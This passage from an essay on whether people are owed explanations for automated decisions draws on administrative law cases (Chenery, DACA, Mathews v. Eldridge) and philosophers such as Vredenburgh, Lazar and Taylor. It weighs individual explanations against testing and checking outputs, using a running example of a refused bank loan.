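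Justice Black, dissenting, thought the majority was sending the case back so that the SEC could use more words, and he was partly right. When the case returned in 1947, Justice Murphy wrote that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Supreme Court upheld the order this time, so the managers got a better explanation but still did not get the shares.

The U.S. Supreme Court defended the rule against this kind of criticism in the DACA case, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California*. In September 2017 the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the programme on the single ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, while the decision was being challenged in several courts, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, issued a memorandum adding other grounds, including the value of sending a message of firm enforcement. The Court refused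 to consider them. It held that the department could explain Duke's original reasoning more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but could not attach new reasons to the old decision.

The government called this a useless formality. The Court replied that people need to know an agency's reasons in time to answer them, and that a challenger shouldn't have to respond to reasons that keep changing. The rule covers late reasons from officials as well as from their lawyers, because the Court's objection was to the timing.

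Timing is an imperfect test of whether a reason is genuine, because even a reason published on the same day as the decision can be a post hoc rationalisation. Schauer suspects that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid, because judges often see the result they want first and look for legal support afterwards. American courts rarely investigate whether an official's stated reason was the real one. They occasionally do, as in 2019, when the Supreme Court concluded that the government had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

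With software, the test can go wrong in both directions. A language model that writes a reason beside every refusal would pass, even if the reason had no influence on the refusal. A counterfactual explanation calculated a year later might seem to fail, even though an agency that has kept the model and the person's data can rerun the original calculation and find out what would have changed the result, which nobody can do with an official's mind. Such an explanation is much closer to the fuller account of the original reasoning that the Supreme Court allows than to Nielsen's additions. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that AI systems do not store information about their decisions unless someone designs them to. An agency that overwrites its model at each retraining may only be able to guess later.

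A court may review a decision without examining the software used to prepare it. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant refused a Canadian work permit objected to the use of Chinook, a program that assembles information from applications for visa officers. The Federal Court agreed that software had assembled the material but found that an officer had made the decision. It reviewed the decision and the record in the ordinary way, and said it would apply the same test whether or not AI had been used.

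### Weighing an explanation against its cost

The usual American method for deciding how much explanation is enough comes from a case about disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that it had provisionally decided he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge disputed one description of his condition, but the agency confirmed its decision and ended the benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his benefits stopped.

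Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out three things to weigh in such a case. The first is the person's interest in what the government is taking away. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would require. The Supreme Court held that Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits ended. He could have one afterwards, and would receive back payments if he won.

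The Court refused Eldridge an earlier hearing, but he already had written reasons and the right to see his file. These were among the safeguards that made an earlier hearing seem unnecessary. He also had them before the decision was final, when a correction could still have prevented the loss of his benefits. Likewise, when an agency uses software, a provisional decision with reasons may be more useful than a longer explanation after the payments have stopped.

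The risk of error is the hardest of the three to estimate. The two sides gave the Court figures from 3.3% to 58.6% for the share of decisions reversed on appeal, depending on which decisions they counted. The low figure included everyone who never appealed, some of whom may not have known they had a case.

Teachers in Houston had much less information than Eldridge. Their school district used scores from a private company's software to judge how much they had improved their pupils' results, and they could lose their jobs over low scores. The company kept its method secret, and the teachers could not check their scores. The district also told them that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district settled.

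Some writers object to this kind of weighing altogether. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that, on a purely economic view, a court could accept an opaque system that made mistakes in small cases if it saved enough money. They contrast this with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that a person who is legally in the right is entitled to win, even if society is worse off as a result. Others hold that refusing to explain a decision is disrespectful even when the decision is correct. These objections are strong where someone may lose their home or liberty and less persuasive for a parking fine, although small mistakes add up when one program makes them thousands of times.

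### Having to suspect a mistake first

Doshi-Velez and colleagues looked across law and everyday life for what makes people think that someone owes them an explanation, and found three conditions. One is that the decision must affect somebody other than the person who made it. An investor may well owe a client an explanation for losing the client's money, but owes nobody an explanation for losing their own savings. Another is that knowing the decision was mistaken must be useful, for example because it could lead to compensation or a better decision next time. A casino gains nothing by learning why a gambler bet on a winning number, because it can't recover the money.

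Finally, there must be some reason to think that a mistake has happened or will happen. The suspicion may come from the information used, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon; from the result, as when a self-driving car swerves off an empty road; or from the setting, as when company directors could profit at their shareholders' expense. The paper connects this condition to a general rule in litigation, under which the person complaining must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to answer.

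Ruth easily meets the first two conditions, because the refusal affects her and the bank could reverse it. But suppose the bank refuses her without giving reasons. The card balance still on its file is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but she doesn't know it is there. She also can't see how the bank treated similar people, so she can't tell that her result is unusual. If she has to show grounds for suspicion before she gets an explanation, she won't get one.

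The condition works better for people who have something to compare their result with. In a 1991 English case, a civil service board awarded a prison officer named Cunningham less than half the compensation for unfair dismissal that an ordinary tribunal would probably have given. The Court of Appeal held that the board had to give reasons for its award. Cunningham could point to the gap because the usual awards were public. The prisoners in *Doody* had no such comparison, and the Lords based the duty to give reasons on the nature of the decision, without first requiring each prisoner to show that something had gone wrong.

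Doshi-Velez and colleagues allow for this. They treat the conditions as matters of degree, so they require less evidence of a mistake when the injury is serious and can be put right. They also note that American judges must explain every criminal sentence so that defendants can discover errors. In areas such as jobs and housing, they add, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one group can be enough to require the decision-maker to respond. These examples suggest applying the third condition to a whole class of decisions. If a lender's records are known to contain mistakes, every refused applicant has a reason to suspect one, even if she cannot identify it. The lender could then send each applicant the figures it used.

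## Deciding what the explanation is for

To decide whether it owes Ruth more than the shortest letter that complies with the law, her bank needs to know what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Some philosophers think an explanation should help the person affected look after her own interests. Others think it should let members of the public check on the people who have power over them, or give customers grounds to trust a company with their data. These aims call for different explanations, some of which might never reach Ruth.

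### Looking after one's own interests

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) gives the most detailed argument. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, she has to show that it protects an important and widely shared interest against a real threat, that it does this better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject it because of the burdens it imposes.

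Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan how to meet those rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he never learns what crime he is accused of. Vredenburgh sees a similar problem in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poor teachers, partly to decide whom to fire. The fired teachers couldn't find anyone to explain their results. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

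Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that people can't realistically avoid and in which some have authority over others. The police are unavoidable because they can use force. A private institution can also be unavoidable if it distributes something people need, such as credit. Those in charge may abuse their power or know little about the people they affect, so those people need a way to protect themselves. Opacity, whether it comes from a secretive office or a neural network, takes that away, because people can't follow a rule or show that an official misapplied it unless they know what it is.

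People may not need an explanation, only some evidence that something has gone wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that he was qualified to do. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and that one piece of evidence was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to complain to the federal agency that deals with job discrimination. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. If they were told only that they had scored "red", they wouldn't know whether the employer had done anything wrong. They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

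A detailed explanation tailored to each person would be too expensive, but a simple one might be useless. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and give the reasons for them, and that experts help people use this information for free. Indiana's automated welfare system shows why this help matters. Claimants received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

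A general description of a rule can make an explanation of a particular case unnecessary. The Australian government's Robodebt system, which was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits, spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, when she claimed benefits. The system would calculate that she earned $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she claimed benefits, and would send her a debt notice. Once she knows that the system averages income this way, she can see what went wrong.

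Unlike the fruit picker, who knew her own earnings and lacked only the rule, Ruth could understand the bank's rule perfectly and still not know that its records include a card balance she has cleared. Vredenburgh's right also contains less explanation than its name suggests. The reasons for a rule are a justification, and the causal information Vredenburgh wants lenders to provide is about what generally helps people repay loans, not about what led the model to put Ruth at 16%. If the aim is to let people correct mistakes, Ruth needs at least the figures the bank used.

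### Answering to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2024) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Software can concentrate this power. Courts across the United States have used COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to inform decisions about whether to detain people before trial. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind it could tell the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. He argues that those who hold such power must have the right to hold it and must follow proper procedures, even when they use it to do good, and that the public must be able to find out whether they meet both conditions.

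Lazar illustrates the last point with a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random. It notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. He thinks the stranger has no authority over you, because you can't check whether the stranger is a constable, even though the town meant to grant that authority.

On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community. They needn't explain every decision as they make it, but they must be able to do so if asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Citizens should be able to learn what rules and data a system uses, whether it treats similar people alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, and who is responsible for it. Lazar can also answer the objection that explanations help people cheat, because where that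 is a danger, the institution can explain the system privately to the public's representatives.

Pamuk adds in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations addressed to individuals can leave them more dependent on the state. Some American child protection agencies use software to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. Pamuk imagines such a system telling parents what to change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and they couldn't question the advice. She would rather have governments justify whole systems to the public, by standards the public has set through politics. This is a good argument against relying on recourse alone. It is less persuasive against telling parents what is in their file, since a mother who discovers that the agency has confused her with someone else becomes less dependent on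 it.

Lazar's argument is much stronger for governments than for companies, because a benefits agency acts in the public's name, while an ordinary company only has the public's permission to operate. Lazar accepts that some of his procedural standards may not apply to ordinary companies. His argument also doesn't guarantee Ruth a letter, because the bank could satisfy it by explaining the model to a regulator.

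### Giving customers grounds for trust

Kim and Routledge (2022) base their argument in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist* on consent. A patient's consent to an operation means little unless the doctor has explained what it involves. But a company that trains models on its customers' data can't fully explain in advance what it will do with the data, because the models change as new data arrive. Kim and Routledge conclude that consent has to rest partly on trust. A company that asks for consent is inviting customers to trust it to follow the rules when something unforeseen happens. Customers need evidence to trust it reasonably, such as the company's readiness to explain itself afterwards.

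Kim and Routledge derive two rights from this. People whom a system has harmed or wronged have a right to a "remedial" explanation. When the Apple Card launched in 2019, Jamie Hansson received a credit limit one-twentieth the size of her husband's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that the company couldn't put this right, or properly apologise, without saying what had happened and who was responsible.

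The other right is to an "updating" explanation, which customers can request even if nothing has gone wrong. Someone who has used a job search site for a year could ask how it has processed her data since she signed up, then decide whether to keep using it. She wouldn't first have to show grounds to suspect a mistake, which Ruth couldn't do.

Kim and Routledge's argument is weakest in its reliance on consent. They accept that it loses much of its force where an institution doesn't need consent. A benefits agency, for example, usually acts under legislation whether claimants agree or not. Lazar doubts that consent to digital services counts for much anyway, because living without them is so hard. Customers could also base their trust on other evidence, such as an independent audit, and Kim and Routledge allow that readiness to explain may not be the only sign of a trustworthy company.

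### The case against a right to explanation

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) agrees that explanations would be valuable because they could help people judge whether a decision was fair, get a better result next time and recognise harm to society. But she doubts that institutions can supply explanations that would do all this.

Taylor first objects that an explanation has to identify something that made a difference to the result, which may be impossible to find in a complex system. Naming a factor also may not be enough. If a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history counted against her, she may want to know whether it mattered as a sign of how responsibly she borrows or only because people with long loan histories tend to be rich. That is a question about reasons, and Taylor thinks it makes no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask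 a cloud why it rained on you. Finally, Taylor argues that a serious right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and technology companies to far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to bank managers. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works.

The first difficulty seems overstated for decisions like Ruth's. The bank can find a factor that made a difference by running her application again with debts of £2,000. Taylor herself leaves open whether such explanations are available. Her point about reasons is stronger, because nobody at the bank chose how much weight the model gives to loan history. But people did choose to give it that information and to use its estimates, and they can be asked why. Checking outcomes could reveal that the bank refuses too many women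 or too many people from one district, but it wouldn't reveal the mistake in Ruth's file. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individuals.

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need* that someone who cares only about outcomes may still want explanations, because software usually advises a person, who may use good advice badly. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates using AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. Explanations might make the advice easier to check, although Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds have made little difference in experiments. He therefore suggests limiting opaque software to a supporting role, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the software.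 However, an official could base the decision on a score and then write a letter that leaves the score out, which would be a post hoc rationalisation.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right more directly. They consider explanations of single official decisions, explanations that democratic principles are said to require, and explanations of whole systems. They argue that in most cases the supposed right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar uses of science in public policy.

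Ruth's case partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg. A copy of the bank's data about her would reveal the card balance, so she wouldn't need an explanation of the model. But they accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose a wrong decision. They consider such cases too rare and scattered to justify a right to explanation.

Explanations may be worth giving even if they rarely expose a mistake. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, and giving reasons would expose 50 wrongful refusals that nothing else would catch. The agency can't tell in advance which 50 they are, so it has to give reasons to all 10,000 claimants. If each explanation costs £2 and each wrongful refusal costs the claimant £4,000, the agency would spend £20,000 to prevent £200,000 in losses. If there were only one such refusal a year, it would spend £20,000 to prevent a £4,000 loss. The disagreement is therefore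 partly about numbers, which will vary between kinds of decision.

Cordasco and Véliz (2026), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object to Vredenburgh's starting point. An explanation can help people defend their interests only if it is true and they can have it checked independently. Cordasco and Véliz argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy whenever a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them beforehand. For example, a theatre choosing a new director may realise what it is looking for only after meeting the candidates. If it had to justify its choice by criteria an outsider could check, it might rely on the candidates' years of experience and choose a worse director. Cordasco and Véliz think something similar happens in AI systems. They conclude that self-advocacy can't support a general right to full explanations, and that when people are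 owed one, the grounds are legality, fairness or trust.

This objection is convincing for directors but much less so for parking permits, where the council has already written down the criteria. Credit falls between the two, because the bank knows what it wants to predict but needs the model to find which factors predict it. Testing would show how much accuracy an explainable model would lose there, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

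### Holding machines to a higher standard than people

If a loan officer had refused Ruth, she might have received two sentences of explanation. A dislike of her clothes might also have influenced the officer without the officer realising it. People are often wrong about their own reasons, and, as with Górski's judge, nobody asks to see inside the officer's brain. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who want to see the inner workings of an algorithm are therefore applying a double standard. They objected to the kind of explanation that people demand, but supported some form of right to an explanation.

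Lazar replies that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. It can say what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. It can give this kind of explanation whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Vredenburgh also applies her argument to both, but she thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict because explaining them takes fewer resources. According to Taylor, the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further and would hold automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than people.

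One argument for a higher standard is that giving a reason commits a person to it, as Schauer pointed out, but doesn't commit a program. A loan officer who gives Ruth a reason for refusing her may apply it to the next applicant too, even if it wasn't the real reason, so it can become true of later decisions. A program that writes explanations for a scoring model doesn't change how the model scores applicants, so giving a false explanation doesn't make it any truer of later decisions.

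Anyone who wants a bank to disclose every weight in its model can fairly be accused of holding AI to a higher standard than people. But it isn't a double standard to ask which figures the bank used and what would have changed the result, since a competent loan officer could answer both questions.

### A benefit refusal, a hiring shortlist and a film recommendation

Suppose first that an agency uses software to refuse a disability benefit. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest here, because the stakes are high and the claimant may be entitled to the money. In such cases she would forbid an opaque system if it left people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. Lazar's argument also applies, so the agency should explain the system to the public. Kim and Routledge add little, since the agency doesn't depend on consent. Cordasco and Véliz's objection hardly arises where legislation states the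 criteria, and they accept legality as one ground for a duty to explain. Taylor's approach would reveal whether the agency refuses people with one condition unusually often, but not whether it has misread one claimant's medical report. Karlan and Kugelberg could say that an appeal would deal with that, but as Vredenburgh observes, an appeals process is little use to people who can't tell whether they should appeal. The agency should therefore tell each claimant which rule she failed to meet and the facts it relied on.

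The arguments are more evenly balanced when an employer uses software to choose 20 of 200 applicants for interview. Vredenburgh regards one employer's decision as less serious than a refusal of credit, and she leaves open how many decisions about jobs require an explanation. When people compete for a benefit, she thinks it matters most that everyone has an equal chance to understand the criteria. Cordasco and Véliz's objection is somewhat persuasive if the employer is still working out what it wants, but not if the software only checks for a driving licence. Lazar's argument would require little of a private employer, while Kim and Routledge's would let applicants ask how it had used their data. Taylor would look at who is selected, which could expose discrimination that no single rejection would reveal. Vredenburgh agrees that such evidence should oblige an employer to justify its methods.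 Together these arguments favour publishing the criteria and monitoring the results over explaining each of the 180 rejections. The case for individual explanations is stronger if many employers use the same test, because an applicant like Behm may then be rejected by all of them for the same reason.

A film recommendation is too minor for Vredenburgh's right to explanation to apply. *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, likewise describes explanation as something of a luxury when little is at stake. Only Kim and Routledge's argument for explanation gives an individual viewer much of a claim. She could claim to know how the company has used her data, which it could show her on a page in her account settings.

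Recommendations can still matter in aggregate. Taylor gives the example of YouTube suggesting a conspiracy theory video for the harmless-sounding reason that it resembles others the viewer has watched. The system may also have learned that people who watch such videos tend to keep watching for hours. An explanation sent to one viewer would do little about this. Taylor would examine how the recommendations affect viewers as a whole, and Lazar would have the company explain the system to the public or its representatives.

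## When testing or checking the output does the job instead

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that a system doesn't need to explain its decisions if a bad result has no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use well enough to trust it, even though it sometimes makes mistakes. Its examples are systems that sort letters by postcode, choose advertisements and stop aircraft colliding.

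Choosing which advertisement to show usually meets the first condition, because seeing the wrong one does people very little harm. Aircraft collision avoidance can meet only the second, since a mistake could kill hundreds of people. A pilot follows the system's instruction to climb without asking for reasons, because engineers have tested the system and airlines have used it for decades.

A refused loan has significant consequences, so Ruth's bank would have to rely on the second condition. But a test can measure only what somebody thought to include in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations become useful when people can't fully specify what they want from a system. They distinguish this from uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, because nobody can calculate the effect of a requirement they left out. A medical system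 designed to lower cholesterol could score very well in tests while recommending drugs that patients soon stop taking. Similarly, a bank can measure how often its model predicts repayment correctly, but it can't list every way its lending might be unfair.

### Outputs that somebody can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, asks whether anyone can check an output without relying on the system that produced it. In one of his examples, software classifies a mole as cancerous, and a doctor takes a biopsy, which shows whether the software was right. Robbins argues that an explanation then has no ethical value. A patient who has the biopsy result gains little from learning that the software reacted to the edge of the mole.

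A biopsy can check the software's result when it flags a mole, but doctors don't normally biopsy the moles it clears. Suppose the software examines 1,000 moles, of which 50 are cancerous, and flags 90, including 45 of the cancers. Biopsies would correct all 45 false alarms, but the five missed cancers would be among the 910 moles that nobody checks. The clinic therefore needs separate evidence about missed cancers, which it could get by following up patients or by having a dermatologist examine a sample of the cleared moles.

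When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the proof passes, it is correct however the system found it. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but they can do that by reading the statement, without an explanation from the AI.

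In games, the result can show whether a decision was good. During a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that a human player had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Observers thought it strange until the rest of the game showed how good it was. Robbins doubts that this works in most of life, where too many other things affect the result. He also accepts that explanations of checkable outputs can help people learn. If the mole software relied on a feature that nobody had linked to cancer, researchers could investigate it, but they could do that once, without sending an explanation to every patient.

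Suppose an employer's software rates a job applicant as "suitable". No test can confirm this rating, because hiring committees reasonably disagree about what makes a good candidate. Robbins points out that even if the applicant does well in the job, a better candidate may have been available. The employer never sees how the people it rejected would have done. To judge the rating, people need to judge the criteria behind it, and they can't do that from the score alone.

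Robbins compares LIME and SHAP to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone without speaking to any of its members. The comparison is a little unfair, since an employer can rerun its software with altered inputs but can't rerun a committee. But he is right that a list of influential inputs doesn't show that they were good reasons for hiring someone. Rather than suggest that the employer use these methods, he recommends avoiding opaque models where people need to understand the decision. In *What machines shouldn't do*, he argues against delegating evaluative judgements to machines at all.

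Ruth's loan falls between the mole and the job applicant. The bank can see whether the people it lent to repaid, so it can check its estimates for them, but it refused Ruth and never learns whether she would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of people the model would refuse and accept some losses in return for the information. That would test the model well, but it still wouldn't show whether refusing Ruth was a mistake.

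### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument for relying on tests comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued, in Buijsman's summary, that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, so there is no reason to hold opaque software to a higher standard. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed or expose patients to unnecessary tests.

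A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was wrong.

London's argument applies to fields in which people don't understand the causes well. It doesn't excuse a benefits agency from explaining its decisions, since legislation defines who qualifies. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. A drug trial shows that the drug makes patients better, whereas a test of diagnostic software often shows only that its answers match past records.

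A model can fit past records because of a pattern that makes it dangerous to use. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. The researchers found the problem by looking at what the model had learned. One response is to use software only for the task its makers tested it on, which here was predicting deaths under existing care. But people may not notice that they have changed the task. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* warns that preferring accurate but opaque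 systems to more interpretable ones may be a "lethal prejudice".

### Reliable and justifiable

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) extends the argument beyond medicine, proposing that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. People trust paracetamol, for example, because of the trials and the regulators behind it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Understanding a system doesn't guarantee trust either. The paper's example is a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs that nobody would trust because it gives people who drive red sports cars a lower chance of receiving one.

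In their view, people who lose out are owed good reasons for the way a system distributes benefits and harms. They describe Tom, a Black patient who is 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. All 50 white patients are ahead of all 50 Black patients, although the white patients are older and in worse health. This result would be hard to justify, and nobody needs to look inside the model to object to it.

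However, a justification may depend on an explanation. Babic and colleagues suggest that society may want race never to count in such decisions. To show that it didn't count against Tom, the hospital would need to know what influenced his position. It could run the model again with only his race changed, but that would amount to a counterfactual explanation. It also wouldn't rule out that something else in his record, such as his address, was standing in for race.

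In *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, Prince and Savulescu (2025) consider accuracy and reliability necessary but not sufficient for using opaque software. Diagnosis suits such software because it depends on evidence about the patient, but deciding who should receive a liver also depends on what is fair, which an accuracy test can't measure.

The patient's wishes matter too. Prince and Savulescu imagine a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. The software recommends a treatment that has worked for 70% of patients, but it can't provide an explanation. Her doctor recommends a treatment with a 50% chance of success and explains why. Prince and Savulescu would let her choose, because after so long without answers she might reasonably prefer the explanation.

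### What the testing has to include

An organisation that wants to offer test results in place of explanations has to test the system on people who resemble those it will be used on. A bank that tested its model on homeowners in their fifties would know little about how well it works for students. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how patients and medical practice differ between hospitals and countries and change over time, which researchers call drift.

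The overall accuracy can also hide a serious problem. Suppose that a bank tests a model on 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 are recent immigrants:

| | Borrowers | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 870 | 97% |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bank could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, although the model is wrong about immigrants six times as often as about everyone else. The kind of error also matters. If 70 of the immigrants repaid their loans, and all 20 errors were predictions that one of those 70 would default, the model would refuse 29% of the immigrants who deserved a loan. The size of the group matters too. If the test had included only 20 immigrants and the model had got 16 right, its accuracy would again be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%.

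According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people can identify bias from figures on outcomes without explaining the model. This is right for groups that the bank has thought to compare and has recorded in its data, but Doshi-Velez and Kim note that some biases become apparent only afterwards.

A high test score may not be enough if the method makes no sense. Buijsman describes a theory of reliability by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma that takes into account expert knowledge as well as test results. On this theory, a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable even if it scored well, because experts know that face shape is not a good indicator of criminality.

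Testing also has to continue once the system is in use. Ruth's bank could compare predicted and actual defaults every month and suspend the model if borrowers with a predicted default rate of 6% began to default at 12%. It would have to repeat the comparison for each group of borrowers, since a recession might affect some much more than others. For sensitive decisions such as organ donation, Prince and Savulescu recommend that people audit each decision before anyone acts on it.

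American medical regulation already distinguishes between advice that a doctor can check and advice that she has to take on trust. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, explains when software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a device. One condition is that they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA regulates software outside the exemption as a medical device. The maker may have to provide evidence that the software is safe and effective. Opaque software can therefore still reach patients, but not through this exemption.

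### What testing can't tell one person

Even if the bank's model is 95% accurate for every group, Ruth can't tell whether she is among the 5% it gets wrong. Another model that performs equally well in tests might also give her a different decision, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

Barreñada and colleagues measured how large such disagreements can be. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium. The models differed in their type, their definitions of measurements such as tumour size, and the patients whose data they were trained on. They performed well on the whole. Given one patient with cancer and one without, they assigned the higher risk to the one with cancer 92% to 93% of the time on average.

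Their estimates for individual patients varied much more. When each model had learned from 10,000 simulated patients, the middle 95% of estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 for one patient. Doctors often treat a risk of 10% as the threshold for surgery, and on average 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of it from the majority. More data hardly helped, since the figure was 12% for models that had learned from only 400 patients. Some of the variation arose because the training data represented hospitals in three countries, which wouldn't be an issue for a bank with customers in only one country. But the bank also has to choose a type of model and decide what to count as debt, and a different choice might have put Ruth at 9% instead of 16%.

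Explaining the model the bank happened to choose wouldn't reveal this. The bank would have to build several good models and see whether they agreed about her. Barreñada and colleagues still think a model is worth using if it improves decisions across a population. They want doctors to consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment with patients, and to let the estimate inform the decision without dictating it.

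### Testing the people as well as the software

The software's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decisions because, as Buijsman argues, people may use good advice badly. In an experiment he cites, Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were deceptive. A group without help was right 55.5% of the time. Another group answered first, saw the verdict of software that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They were right only 53.9% of the time, because when they disagreed with the software, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

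Telling people how accurate the software is may not help much either. In another study, participants agreed with a system 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. The recruiters described earlier made the opposite mistake by putting in less effort when their software was better.

These results are a good reason not to assume that decisions made with the software are as accurate as the software itself. But they support better testing at least as much as they support explanations. A hospital could count the mistakes in doctors' final diagnoses with and without the software. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, concern for outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

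Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes is harder to answer with more testing. A person may accept every fact in her file but dispute the system's conclusion, and she can't do that properly without knowing its reasoning. Developers need to understand mistakes too. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, people could easily guess why, but the causes of other errors are less obvious. Testing can count these errors without showing how to prevent them. Buijsman admits that explanations may not show this either, since developers can often do little except retrain the system on different data.

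He adds that procedural arguments, such as Vredenburgh's and Lazar's, would apply even if the outcomes were the same. Even if the model had a perfect record, Ruth would still have no way to take part in a decision about her own life.

Buijsman gives examples of how opaque software could play the supporting role he recommends. One system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and the doctor then uses the test results to explain the diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and a warning from either could lead to further tests. This approach found more cancers and saved radiologists time. A health insurer used software to approve straightforward claims automatically. Employees assessed the rest without its help, so anyone whose claim was rejected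 could get reasons from the person who made the decision.

Ruth's bank could copy the insurer by approving low-risk applications automatically and sending the rest to loan officers who don't see the scores. This would cost more, and the officers would know that the model had not approved these applicants. If they refused nearly all of them, the model would in effect still be making the decisions.

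### When checking is enough

Checking an AI's output can replace explaining it when the check would catch the mistakes an explanation is meant to catch, in time to prevent serious harm. A proof checker does this for every step of a proof. A biopsy does it for a patient whose mole the software has flagged, but not for one whose mole it has wrongly cleared. If nobody can check individual outputs, test results may be enough, provided that the tests cover the whole process, including the people in it, and that the organisation reports errors by group and keeps monitoring them. Even this may be unnecessary when little is at stake, as with most advertisements.

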